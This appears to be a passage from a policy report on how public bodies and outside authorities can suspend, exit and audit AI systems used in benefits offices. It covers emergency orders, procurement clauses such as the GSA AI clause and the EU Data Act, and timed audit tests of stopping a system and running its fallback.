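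Renewal can become automatic. If the Dublin office needs nine months to replace its score and first discusses renewal in November, it will have to renew in December whatever the evidence shows. The clause should require the decision at least nine months ahead, by the end of March for a permission that ends on 31 December. It should also require a recent test of the fallback, so that the people deciding know they can refuse.

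### The case for wider powers

The argument for giving outside authorities more power to stop AI systems is that agencies have been slow to stop their own. Agencies in Australia and Michigan could have done so at any time but delayed. The EU's duty to suspend still leaves the decision to the agency using the system. Unlike these agencies, an outside authority has no savings target to meet or contract to defend.

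Perez would go further for AI agents, with emergency legislation. It would let the supervising agency order companies that host models, supply computing power or carry an agent's requests to interrupt a particular activity when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm.

But an authority can be wrong to order a stop, and the damage can continue after the stop ends. During the US drilling ban, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and permits for deepwater wells fell sharply. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt. In the earlier example, staff at the larger benefits office would need thirteen weeks to clear the queue from each week of a mistaken stop.

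An authority can also stop a system for bad reasons. The June 2026 directive gave Anthropic no details of the government's concern, and a federal judge found that one of the Pentagon's measures against the company was unlawful retaliation for its views. A new minister might suspend a system because it was a predecessor's achievement, or because it paid claims faster than the budget allowed, and could describe either decision as caution about AI.

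These dangers are a reason to limit the power rather than withhold it, because the bodies that run the systems are no more neutral than a minister. Perez proposes that every emergency order should:

- identify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users;
- state its reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the authority shows afresh that it is necessary;
- set the conditions for restarting and name who may certify that they are met;
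- be open to prompt review.

A court can test written reasons, which makes a political motive harder to hide. Requiring new evidence also addresses the problem in the drilling case, because the authority could not simply reissue an order that a court had blocked.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the homeland security secretary order large developers to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The developer could then appeal to a federal court. The order would stay in force throughout, so a mistaken order could last a week before the secretary had to answer. The bill sets no limit on how long an order may last and no conditions for ending it.

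If a suspension order lapses after 14 days, a faulty score could return to use because the authority missed a deadline. The law can avoid this by giving the office its own duty, separate from the order. When the order ends, the authority can no longer compel the office to suspend the score, but the office must keep the score suspended while it has reason to think the score presents a risk.

An order affecting a public service also needs to specify what happens to the people waiting. An order against the Dublin office's score could require existing payments to continue and pause the deadlines on open claims. It could let the office use the score again once an outside examiner had checked a random sample of claims and found that the score no longer flagged people merely for having moved. The office would then know from the first day what it had to prove, and a minister who disliked the result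 would have to give reasons for adding a new condition.

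## What procurement contracts can require

A public body can write many of the duties that AI law leaves out into its contract with the supplier. For example, it can require the supplier to switch off a risk score within an hour, keep logs for three years or help with a changeover. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, while several companies still want the work.

Unlike a law, a contract binds only the office and its supplier, so Joan can't normally enforce it. If the office never uses its right to suspend the score, the score stays in use.

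### Binding rules and optional templates

The main US rules on lock-in are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), an Office of Management and Budget memorandum (M-25-22) on federal purchases of AI. It applies to contracts and renewals from about the end of September 2025. Where applicable, agencies must include terms that reduce lock-in, but they can choose which ones. Examples include portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and clear pricing. Much of the rest is advice, such as that agencies "should", where practicable, decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. The memorandum neither requires nor recommends a contractual right to suspend a system.

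A newer clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) is stricter but covers less. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (from the law firm Wiley) explains that it applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. It would cover the medical summaries in Joan's office but not the statistical risk score. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause remains GSA policy until the agency rescinds it or completes formal rulemaking.

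| Instrument | Force | Main use in stopping or leaving |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Binds most US federal agencies, though many parts are optional | Terms against lock-in |
| US executive order of July 2025 | Binds federal agencies that buy language models | Supplier in breach pays decommissioning costs |
| GSA's AI clause | Binds suppliers whose contracts contain it | Suspension, notice of changes, deletion |
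| EU Data Act | Binds cloud suppliers with customers in the EU | Notice periods, export, switching charges |
| EU model clauses for buying AI | Optional | The AI Act's requirements as promises to the buyer |
| Australia's AI model clauses | Optional | Terms for buying AI, and for suppliers that use AI in other services |

The EU's model clauses have become more useful since the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because an office that adopts the full version now can demand human oversight and logs by contract before the law requires them. But the clauses leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so an office could gain the ability to stop a system and still owe the full fee after stopping it.

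### Before the office signs

Each bidder should submit an exit plan with its offer. For Joan's office, the plan would list every connector, data format and setting that a new supplier would need, along with who would do each job in the handover and at what price. Without a plan, the office may discover after five years that nobody knows how the score reaches the payment program. Every new connector makes the plan out of date, so the contract should require the supplier to update it each year.

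The Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* prompts buyers to consider exit strategies, fallbacks and whether they could export their data and models. It is advisory, and for ready-made products it focuses on licences and access. Buyers of these products also need an exit plan, because they have the least control over how the product works.

The office should also include exit costs when it compares prices. Suppose supplier A charges £400,000 a year and would cost £1.2 million to leave, while supplier B charges £500,000 a year and would cost £300,000 to leave. Including exit costs, A costs £3.2 million over five years and B costs £2.8 million, although A would be slightly cheaper over ten years. Bidders have a reason to understate exit costs, so the contract should make their quoted exit charges a binding maximum. The office still has to estimate its own costs, such as retraining,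 and may get them wrong.

Under M-25-22, agencies can also favour bidders whose offers don't include minimum spending requirements, tied products or exclusive discounts. GSA's agreement with Microsoft comes close to including such terms, because it makes Copilot free for agencies with a G5 licence.

Finally, each bidder should demonstrate that its scoring can be switched off. M-25-22 advises agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, and the office could include this test in one. It might give each bidder a copy of the office's workflow with 1,000 invented claims and have the bidder switch off scoring after 500. Staff would then check that no later claim received a score and that the payment software kept working. This would expose a product with no usable switch before the office depended on it, but it can't show that the switch will still work after three years and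 many updates.

### While the system is in use

Under GSA's clause, the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". According to Will, the June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with performance problems. The final wording suits a benefits office better, because a manager who sees thirty unusual scores can rarely prove on the first morning that the system is at fault.

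An unlimited right can also be misused. The same clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use such a phrase to reject content they dislike (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Requiring officials to give written reasons would make this harder, just as it would make an authority's emergency orders harder to misuse.

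The right to suspend should also carry no penalty, since an office that must pay for the score during a suspension has a reason to keep using it. Occasional suspensions cost the supplier little, though suppliers may object that they can't plan around income that might stop at any moment. If the score costs £120,000 a year and the supplier expects one month-long suspension every ten years, it loses an average of £1,000 a year, which it can add to its price.

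The office also needs a separate switch for each AI feature and a promise that updates won't turn a feature back on. Otherwise it might have to either keep an unwanted summary tool or shut down the software that holds every claim. M-25-22 is little help with such features because it exempts common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, but GSA's clause does cover document and productivity tools with a language model. A switch and the right to use it won't help caseworkers who can no longer meet their targets without the summaries.

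Notice of model changes prevents a different failure, in which staff keep checking for old mistakes after the system has started making new ones. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes two relevant terms in GSA's clause. The supplier must report a harmful change within seven days of identifying it, so the report may come after the change has reached claimants. Before replacing a model, the supplier must also make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major change or 15 for a minor one.

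Thirty days is too short for an office without a test set, because two caseworkers would need longer than that just to prepare one. Zava also notes that OpenAI scheduled its testing tools to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day that Anthropic was due to retire one of its Claude models. A customer that tested that model with those tools would have lost both at once. A useful rule in M-25-22 is that agencies running independent tests must use data they have defined themselves, and the supplier should not have access to it.

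Many suppliers build on a model that another company controls. BSA, a software industry association, objected to a draft of GSA's clause because most of the duties it imposed concerned things that only the model's developer could change. The final clause partly reflects this objection. If another company retires the model, the supplier has five business days to pass on the notice and must make best efforts to provide access to the successor. This limit on the supplier's duties is sensible, but the office still loses the model on the date the developer sets. A clause that lets the office return to the previous version, which M-25-22 encourages, also doesn't help once the developer has withdrawn that version.

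The last term for this period is access to logs, which the office needs to find the people a faulty system affected. The contract can require the supplier to keep the logs for three years, rather than the AI Act's minimum of six months, and to supply them in a form that staff can search. For AI agents, GSA's clause requires a summary of the recorded actions, the sources used and the human reviewers' access. A supplier that can't provide this when it wins the contract may offer an interim method while it develops the capability. The clause also includes a warning that such a record is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning. The record could show that Joan's claim went to review because of a score, but it might not show that her two addresses caused the score.

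### A suspension clause, tested on Joan's claim

In plain words, a suspension clause for Joan's office might read:

> The operations manager or her deputy may suspend any AI feature at any time by written notice. Within one hour, the supplier must stop the feature from receiving or affecting cases, including through scheduled jobs, and confirm this in writing. All other features must keep working. Within one working day, the supplier must list every open case the feature has affected. It must keep all logs and settings. The office pays no fee for the feature while it is off and no penalty for suspending it. The feature stays off until the office orders its return in writing.

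The manager sends her notice at ten on Monday morning. By eleven the supplier has stopped the scoring and cancelled the job that would have rescored every open claim at two the next morning. It has also confirmed the stop, which the AI Act does not require anyone to do. But the list of affected cases isn't due until ten on Tuesday, and the letter asking Joan to prove her address leaves at six on Monday evening. The clause should give the supplier four hours to deliver the list instead of one working day. The list would then arrive by two on Monday afternoon, leaving a clerk four hours to pull the letter from the post.

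Because the clause requires all other features to keep working, the routing rule still sorts new claims even though they have no score, and the program that closes unanswered claims keeps running. The clause therefore needs one more sentence: "Until the office decides otherwise, the supplier must hold any new case that depends on the feature and must not close a case automatically." Joan's claim then stays open even if her letter has already gone out.

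The fee term could also have no effect if the supplier sells the score in one package with email and storage, because the supplier can then argue that the score has no fee to cancel. The contract therefore needs a separate price for each feature.

Even the corrected clause doesn't provide anyone to read the claims on hold, so the office still needs its own fallback.

### When the contract ends

The office needs its data and configuration in formats that another system can use. The export should include the meaning of each field and status code, the routing thresholds, the prompts and the access rules. Loading a trial export into an empty database each year would reveal any missing fields while the supplier is still obliged to fix them.

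The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers in the EU a legal right to switch suppliers. Contracts can require them to give at most two months' notice. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete its part of the move. If that is technically unfeasible, the supplier can take up to seven months but must explain why. Customers have at least another 30 days to retrieve their data.

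Suppose the Dublin version of Joan's office gives notice on 1 February. The notice period ends by 1 April and the transition by 1 May, but a replacement that takes nine months won't be ready until 1 November. Under the Data Act, the customer may extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate, and the supplier must keep the service running in the meantime. The office should ask for this extension at the start, because otherwise a supplier that meets the standard timetable would leave it without a system for six months.

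Suppliers may charge no more than their own costs for switching until 12 January 2027, when a ban on switching charges takes effect. The ban doesn't cover ordinary fees or penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and it exempts services built mostly to one customer's order. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter switching rules for custom-made services under older contracts, so an office with such a contract should check the text in force.

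A British office has to negotiate its own cap on exit charges. The cap prevents a supplier from setting the price of leaving after the customer has decided to go, but it doesn't reduce the customer's own costs. In the earlier example, migration would cost Joan's office £5 million and the risk of a failed changeover would add £2 million, against savings of £6 million. If £400,000 of the migration cost were the supplier's charges, banning them entirely would reduce the total to £6.6 million. The office would still stay, because leaving would cost more than it saved.

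Termination assistance terms require the supplier to keep the old service running during the changeover and explain it to whoever takes over. The NHS's contract with Palantir includes such a term. A contract can require the supplier to attend meetings, but it can't easily ensure that the supplier's engineers are helpful. The office will get more from a contract that lists specific results, such as a working export and a tested copy of each connector, and holds back part of the final payment until the supplier delivers them.

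A contract can require deletion with proof, so that a former supplier doesn't keep Joan's medical file or a model trained on it. According to Zava, GSA's clause covers tuned models, search indexes, caches, backups and anything derived from them, and requires the supplier to document the deletion in writing. That document is still the supplier's own statement, and an outsider would struggle to confirm that no copy survives. The clause also lets the agency direct otherwise in writing, and the office should use this to delay deletion until it has exported what it needs and sealed the evidence for people's claims.

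### Who pays when the supplier is at fault

A US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to charge a language-model supplier for decommissioning costs if they end its contract over a breach it has had time to fix. The order mainly addressed political bias in models. GSA's March 2026 draft contract clause accordingly made suppliers liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs", according to LexBlog. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft added a cap on these costs and a requirement to give the supplier notice and time to fix the problem. The final clause sets the cap at 25% of the affected order's value.

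The cap addresses suppliers' fair objection to paying the full cost of migration. Suppose a supplier earns £400,000 a year from Joan's office and sees a 5% chance each year of a breach that would make it pay for the £5 million migration. Its expected cost is £250,000 a year, more than half its income from the contract, so a careful company would raise its price steeply or not bid. A cap of £100,000 reduces the expected cost to £5,000 a year, but the office would then recover only 2% of what it spends on leaving.

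The rule also doesn't help if the supplier has kept its promises. An office that stops using a score because it works poorly can't charge the supplier unless the contract defined how well the score had to work. Joan's office could, for example, make it a breach if staff found errors in fewer than 10% of the claims the score flagged.

Industry had other complaints about the clause. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens. Will reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation said even the final version could keep technology companies from selling to government, and that Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The clause has applied for less than two months, so it is too early to tell whether fewer companies will bid. Agencies can limit that risk by reserving the strictest terms for systems that affect people's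 income, care or liberty.

### Portable data and escrow

Even a complete export won't give the office a working system. It would contain every score Joan's claim received, but the office couldn't use it to score a new claim. The Data Act's right to export covers the customer's inputs and the resulting outputs, but excludes the supplier's protected technology, which normally includes the model.

Owning a tuned model may not help either. M-25-22 suggests giving agencies rights to models produced under the contract. Suppose the supplier tunes a language model on 20,000 of the office's files. The office may receive only a small file of adjustments that works with the exact model it was made for, which belongs to someone else. If the developer has retired that model, the office can no longer use the file.

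Software contracts often address this problem through escrow. The supplier deposits its code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. This could work well for Joan's risk score, which is a small statistical model that runs on an ordinary computer. Depositing the model, the code that prepares the data and instructions might be enough. The office should have a technician rebuild the system from the deposit once a year, because a single missing file may make the deposit worthless.

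Escrow offers much less for a hosted language model. The company that sells the summaries probably rents the model from its developer and can't deposit a model it doesn't own. Even if the developer agreed to deposit it, the office would need expensive processors, engineers who could run the model, and a source of security updates. Release can also take weeks if the supplier disputes it, and a government order that cuts off customers might forbid it. Escrow can still preserve the parts the summary supplier wrote itself, such as the connectors and prompts, which would shorten a move to another model.

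### Buyers with little bargaining power

GSA can insist on its clause because it buys for the whole US government. A town council that spends £30,000 a year on a chatbot will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. A legal right like the one in the Data Act helps small buyers most, because they don't have to negotiate for it.

Buyers can also purchase jointly. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that more than four in five of the US state AI contracts in one large collection came through the joint purchasing programme of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. One state negotiates the contract and others adopt it. This gives small buyers more bargaining power, but the other states also adopt any omissions, so if the first state leaves out a right to suspend the system,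 dozens of others may sign without one.

Kim and Kesari also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from Utah, California and Florida. They found that 77% were boilerplate, while only 5.3% concerned transparency, such as audit rights, and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. They propose that states adopt standard AI clauses, review risky purchases more closely, and require suppliers to complete a fact sheet on each system's data, performance and limits.

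Standard clauses help states that have little bargaining power, because a supplier that has accepted them in one state will find them harder to refuse in the next. San José's review process limits delays by approving low-risk purchases quickly and examining only the risky ones in depth. The city started the GovAI Coalition, which now has members in 900 government agencies and bars suppliers from its procurement committee. But the minimum list of clauses that Kim and Kesari recommend covers data, bias tests, explanations, security breaches and performance, and omits suspension, fallback and help with leaving a supplier, so a state could adopt the entire list and still have no right to turn a system off.

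They may also expect too much from testing clauses, which they think could have revealed the errors in Michigan's MiDAS system before it harmed tens of thousands of people. A test might well have done so, but the agency had probably already had warning from the appeals it lost, and it had the power to stop using the system. The contract would also have needed a term requiring suspension after a bad test result.

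### A break point early enough to use

Contract rights often go unused because the date for using them comes too late. Kim and Kesari report that the state AI contracts in the collection last seven years on average. They recommend shorter contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal".

Suppose Joan's office needs six months to choose a new supplier and nine months to change over, fifteen months in all. Under a three-year contract, it must decide by month 21 whether to leave, so it needs the test results by about month 18.

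By the same arithmetic, a contract can be too short. Under a two-year contract, the office would have to decide by month nine, when it had barely finished training its staff. Under a one-year contract, it would have to decide three months before the contract began. Short contracts suit tools that an office can replace quickly, such as one that drafts routine letters. A three-year contract with a decision at month 21 is more realistic for the risk score, provided that the office can suspend the score at any time before then.

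Somebody must also be required to act at month 21. The office could adopt a rule that it opens a new competition then unless the manager has signed a statement that the system passed its test. If she forgets, the office has to run a competition it may not need, but Joan's payments continue. This would be safer than having the contract end automatically unless the manager signs a renewal, because a missed deadline might then cut off a useful system with nothing to replace it.

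## How auditors can test whether a system can be stopped and removed

An auditor independent of both the office and the supplier can find out whether the office could manage without the system by having staff stop it, work without it and rehearse replacing it under controlled conditions. An accuracy test before renewal doesn't show this, because a system that is right 95% of the time may still have no working off switch.

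### An audit in eight steps

The auditor has to find out whether an office can act or only has the documents. Frimpong uses the term "paper compliance" for organisations that have governance documents and oversight forms but lack the capacity, clear accountability or legitimacy to act on them. The last column of the table lists signs of paper compliance.

| Step | Evidence to ask for | Measurement | Sign of a paper exercise |
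|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the AI systems in the decision chain | Invoices, software settings, login records | Share of the systems found that the office had already listed | The list has products but not the AI features inside them |
| 2. Map what depends on each | Data flows, scheduled jobs, recipients of each output | Links in the traffic logs that the map omits | Nobody has changed the map since the purchase |
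| 3. Name who may stop it | Signed authority for one person and a deputy | Minutes to reach either of them at an unannounced hour | Only a committee can give the order |
| 4. Run a timed stop | Logs of the test | Minutes until the system affects no more cases, and cases that slip through | The only proof is a picture of the switch |
| 5. Work on the fallback for a set period | Decisions staff made without any AI tool | Share of the normal load settled, and the error rate | The capacity figure is an estimate |
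| 6. Rehearse replacement | A dated record of each job | Months from start to full service | The exit plan has no dates or names |
| 7. Check the contract dates | The signed contract and its amendments | Months until the renewal decision, minus months to replace | The office knows only the expiry date |
| 8. Trace residual records | Past cases, followed into every file and partner's database | Share of copies the office can find | The office deleted the model and closed the project |

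An official register is a poor starting point for an auditor's list of systems. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these were in the government's algorithm register, though not all had to be, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). The list should also include systems that use hand-written rules, since Robodebt and MiDAS caused harm through simple automation. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* explains that the Dutch auditors' framework covers both simple rules and machine learning.

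To check who may stop the system, the auditor can phone the office at ten on a Friday night, about when a British office would have lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. NIST suggests asking whether the people who receive concerns have "authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". The auditor can ask whether the duty officer has this authority or can only take a message.

### Testing the stop and the fallback

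The safest place for a timed stop is a copy of the office's workflow filled with invented claims. An auditor might enter 60 claims, 20 each through the website, the telephone team's screen and the paper-form import. The manager then orders the stop without warning staff, who follow the office's stop sequence. The auditor watches until the next morning, in case a scheduled job rescores the claims at 2 a.m.

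If none of the 60 claims slips through, the true share could still be about 5%. A larger test would narrow that range, but including every route is more important. An overlooked route might let through every claim that uses it, and sending 1,000 claims through the website would not reveal a fault in the paper-form import.

Auditors can run the fallback test with the system on, but they need real staff and real claims. The invented office that receives 10,000 claims a week has 70 caseworkers. The auditor picks seven by lot, because a manager might choose the fastest. For two weeks, the seven decide a random sample of all claims without any AI tool, including the summaries. If they decide 700 claims, each has decided 50 a week, so all 70 could decide 3,500 a week, or 35% of the claims the office receives. The office has spare capacity for 500 claims a week, which is enough to run this test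 without creating a queue.

A one-day trial would make the fallback look better than it is, because staff can postpone meetings and phone calls for a day. The auditor should also have a different caseworker redo 100 of the 700 decisions. If the new decisions often differ from the originals, the office may have kept up its speed by deciding carelessly.

The *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tells auditors to collect assessments of how work is divided between people and the AI system. These assessments can show in advance which tasks staff no longer do themselves, and the auditor should make sure the sample includes those tasks.

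### Testing replacement and what remains

An office can time parts of a replacement, though rehearsing all of it would nearly mean carrying it out. It could export 1,000 old claims, load them into an empty database, connect a second tool to a copy of the workflow, and submit a security application and wait for the first reply. The auditor then adds up the times for the steps that must happen in sequence. If security approval takes 12 weeks, testing on real files 9, training 6 and a gradual takeover 12, replacement takes 39 weeks, or about nine months. Doubling the number of trainers might save three weeks but would not shorten security approval.

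To test whether the office can find residual records, the auditor could choose 50 past claims that the system flagged and ask the office where each flag went. The auditor then asks the fraud team, the council and other recipients separately. If they hold 120 copies and the office knew of 90, it could find 75% of them. For each kind of residue, Frimpong proposes a question that evidence can answer, such as whether current records still contain the system's classifications, whether the workflow still assumes its outputs, and who is responsible for repairs today. The auditor can ask the first and third questions while the system is still running and the people who know the answers still work there.

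### A worked result

Suppose the audit of the larger office produces these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to stop | 4 minutes |
| Load the fallback can carry | 35% |
| Time to replace | 9 months |
| Renewal decision due | In 6 months |

Four minutes after the order, the workflow gate was holding every claim the system had touched, and nothing changed overnight. The switch works, but the fallback carries only 35% of the load, so within two weeks the backlog would reach 13,000 claims, the most the service can tolerate. Replacing the system would take until three months after the renewal decision is due, even if work began today.

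The auditors conclude that the office can suspend the system briefly but cannot replace it before renewal. A report that said only "the office can stop the system" would be accurate about switching it off, but it would mislead readers by leaving out these limits.

The auditor should recommend that the office start the replacement now and negotiate a short extension instead of a full renewal. Three months would cover the gap only if every job finished on time, so six would be safer. If the supplier will sell only a three-year term, the office should insist on a right to leave without penalty from month nine.

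The office should also strengthen the fallback by adding the simple rule for renewing unchanged claims. The fallback would then handle 75% of the load, and the office could manage for about five weeks instead of two.

This verdict alone doesn't justify stopping the system today. The auditor also has to investigate whether it is harming people. If the harm comes from wrongful refusals, the office could suspend only automatic refusals. Suppose 700 of the 7,000 claims the system settles each week are refusals. Staff have the spare capacity to decide 500 of these, so the queue would grow by 200 a week and reach 7,800 after nine months, well within the limit of 13,000. The office could therefore protect people from automatic refusals until the replacement was ready. This would not stop the system from approving claims wrongly or paying the wrong amounts.

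### What existing frameworks ask for

Auditors don't have to invent all of this, but most existing frameworks ask for documents rather than tests.

NIST's *AI RMF Playbook* gives voluntary suggestions for applying the institute's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now updating. GOVERN 1.7 calls for decommissioning policies, which should cover continuity, dependent systems, migration to a replacement, and where and for how long to store a retired model. NIST also lists usernames and passwords among the things an organisation may have to preserve, because people may need them to log in to an archived model.

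In MANAGE 2.4, NIST asks organisations to regularly review their bypass procedures and the thresholds for using them, and to set criteria for bringing a system back. Elsewhere in the guidance, it tells organisations to "verify contingency processes" for mission-critical systems, including those from outside suppliers. That is closer to a test, but an office could claim to have verified a plan by reading it.

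Under GAO's framework, auditors check whether an agency has metrics for deciding when to retire a system and procedures for doing so. They check this by collecting and reviewing assessments and interviewing staff, but they test a model's performance by running test cases through it. The same approach would suit retirement, with auditors running test cases through the workflow after staff have switched the model off.

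The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint white paper on auditing machine learning. Beckstrom's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* summarises it and suggests asking whether an agency can maintain a model after outside consultants leave. The Norwegian audit office, Riksrevisjonen, based the questions in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* partly on the white paper. The framework asks how an agency tests its backups, which is useful, although a backup restores the same system. For bought systems, it asks whether the supplier has agreed to continuous support or the agency has explored alternatives, so an agency with a long support contract could satisfy the question without considering how to leave the supplier.

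The Norwegian scoring method could also hide the lack of a replacement for a system. Auditors rate each requirement low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and calculate a percentage for each principle. The robustness and security principle has sixteen questions, so a bought system rated high on fifteen and low on support and alternatives would score 94%. For stopping and removal, an auditor should report each result separately, because being able to stop a system in four minutes doesn't make up for having nothing to replace it with.

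The decommissioning steps in the Australian government's AI technical standard start after an agency has decided to retire a system, so they don't show whether an agency that hasn't yet decided would be able to retire its system.

The clearest testing requirement is in financial regulation. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires these firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions, to test the plans sufficiently and to review them periodically. How much testing is sufficient depends on the firm's size and risks, so a small insurer might do far less than a large bank. DORA does not cover benefits offices, but a government could adopt the same rule for its own services.

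| Basis | Who uses it | Test or document |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, GOVERN 1.7 | Any organisation, voluntarily | Document |
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | Any organisation, voluntarily | Document, with regular reviews |
| GAO, practice 4.4 | Auditors of US federal agencies | Documents and interviews |
| Riksrevisjonen's questions | Auditors of Norwegian central government | Mostly documents, with a question about backup tests |
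| Australian technical standard | Australian government agencies | A plan, then action when a system retires |
| DORA, Article 28 | Financial firms in the EU | Test |

### What public audits have examined

An audit can reveal weaknesses in an agency's ability to leave a supplier even when it wasn't designed to test for them. In 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that a minister had no information on the quality of one algorithm and referred the auditors to the supplier. A ministry in that position can't judge whether a replacement would be better, and it would struggle to write the specification for one.

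It is hard to say how often auditors tested whether AI systems could be stopped or exited in 2025 and 2026, partly because they have no common standard to report against. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, write that the public sector has no standard requirements for AI audits. Tran examined national indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and concluded that they largely do not measure the practical ability to correct or leave a system.

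A tool's errors are easier to report than whether it can be stopped. *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (DutchNews.nl, February 2026) reported another Dutch case of faulty algorithms. Errors give a service a reason to stop using a tool, but its managers also need to know how many cases staff could assess without it.

The *AI auditing tool*, which the UK's National Audit Office developed with its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands, would be a good place to add such tests. Its catalogue already covers change control and live operation, and public bodies can use the tool to prepare for an audit. Adding tests of how quickly a system can be stopped and how well the fallback works would give auditors in the six countries results they could compare.

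### When a live test could hurt people

Testing the live service gives the best evidence, because a copy may lack a forgotten scheduled job or a recently added connection. NIST's reading list includes Chaos Monkey, a program that Netflix uses to shut down parts of its live service at random and check that the rest keeps running. A benefits office should not experiment in the same way, because a failed payment could cause a claimant to miss her rent, which is far more serious than a film freezing for a few seconds.

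The systems that could do the most harm need the most frequent tests, but they are also the most dangerous to stop while in use. An auditor can therefore test them often on a copy, and less often or never on people's actual cases.

| What the system does | Stop test | Fallback test | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts routine letters | Turn it off in the live service for a morning | Staff write the letters that morning | Every two years |
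| Scores or routes claims | On a copy, then live for one type of claim | A few caseworkers decide a random sample by hand | Every year |
| Calculates payments or hours of care | On a copy | Staff recalculate past cases and compare the results | Every six months and after major changes |

Before any live test, the office should decide when to end it. For example, it could turn scoring back on if more than 300 claims are waiting or if any payment is at risk. This limit is reasonable in a drill because nobody has found a fault in the system, but it would be dangerous in a real suspension.

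An even cheaper test is a discussion around a table, in which the auditor describes a stop at ten on Monday morning and asks each person what they would do next. The auditor often finds that two people each expect the other to phone the supplier. The discussion can't show how long the work takes, so it should never be the only evidence for a system that affects people's income or care.

### When the supplier refuses or the office ignores the result

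A supplier may refuse to let an auditor into its systems, citing security or trade secrets, and some of its concerns may be genuine if other customers share the same servers. The auditor can still test everything on the office's side, because the office does not need the supplier's permission to hold claims at its own gate, revoke its own credentials or work without the product. The auditor could also watch the supplier's engineers carry out a stop and then compare their account with the office's logs.

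Some questions will remain open, such as whether the supplier can export five years of claims. Tran's review treats a capacity as unresolved, not absent, when evidence is missing. An auditor should likewise record "not shown" rather than a pass or a failure. The office should still plan as though the export will fail, because otherwise it would find out whether the export works only after giving notice.

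Auditors can rarely order an agency to stop using a system, and a favourable report can help keep a bad system running. Australian ministers cited the Ombudsman's 2017 report to defend Robodebt. A minister could likewise cite the four-minute stop as proof that the larger office controls its system. The auditor can make this harder by reporting the two-week limit and the three-month gap in the same sentence as the four minutes.

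Each recommendation should have a named official and a date, and the official should accept it or explain in writing why not. In the worked example, the auditor should return after three months. If the office hasn't started the replacement by then, the auditor can tell parliament while three months remain to negotiate a short extension.
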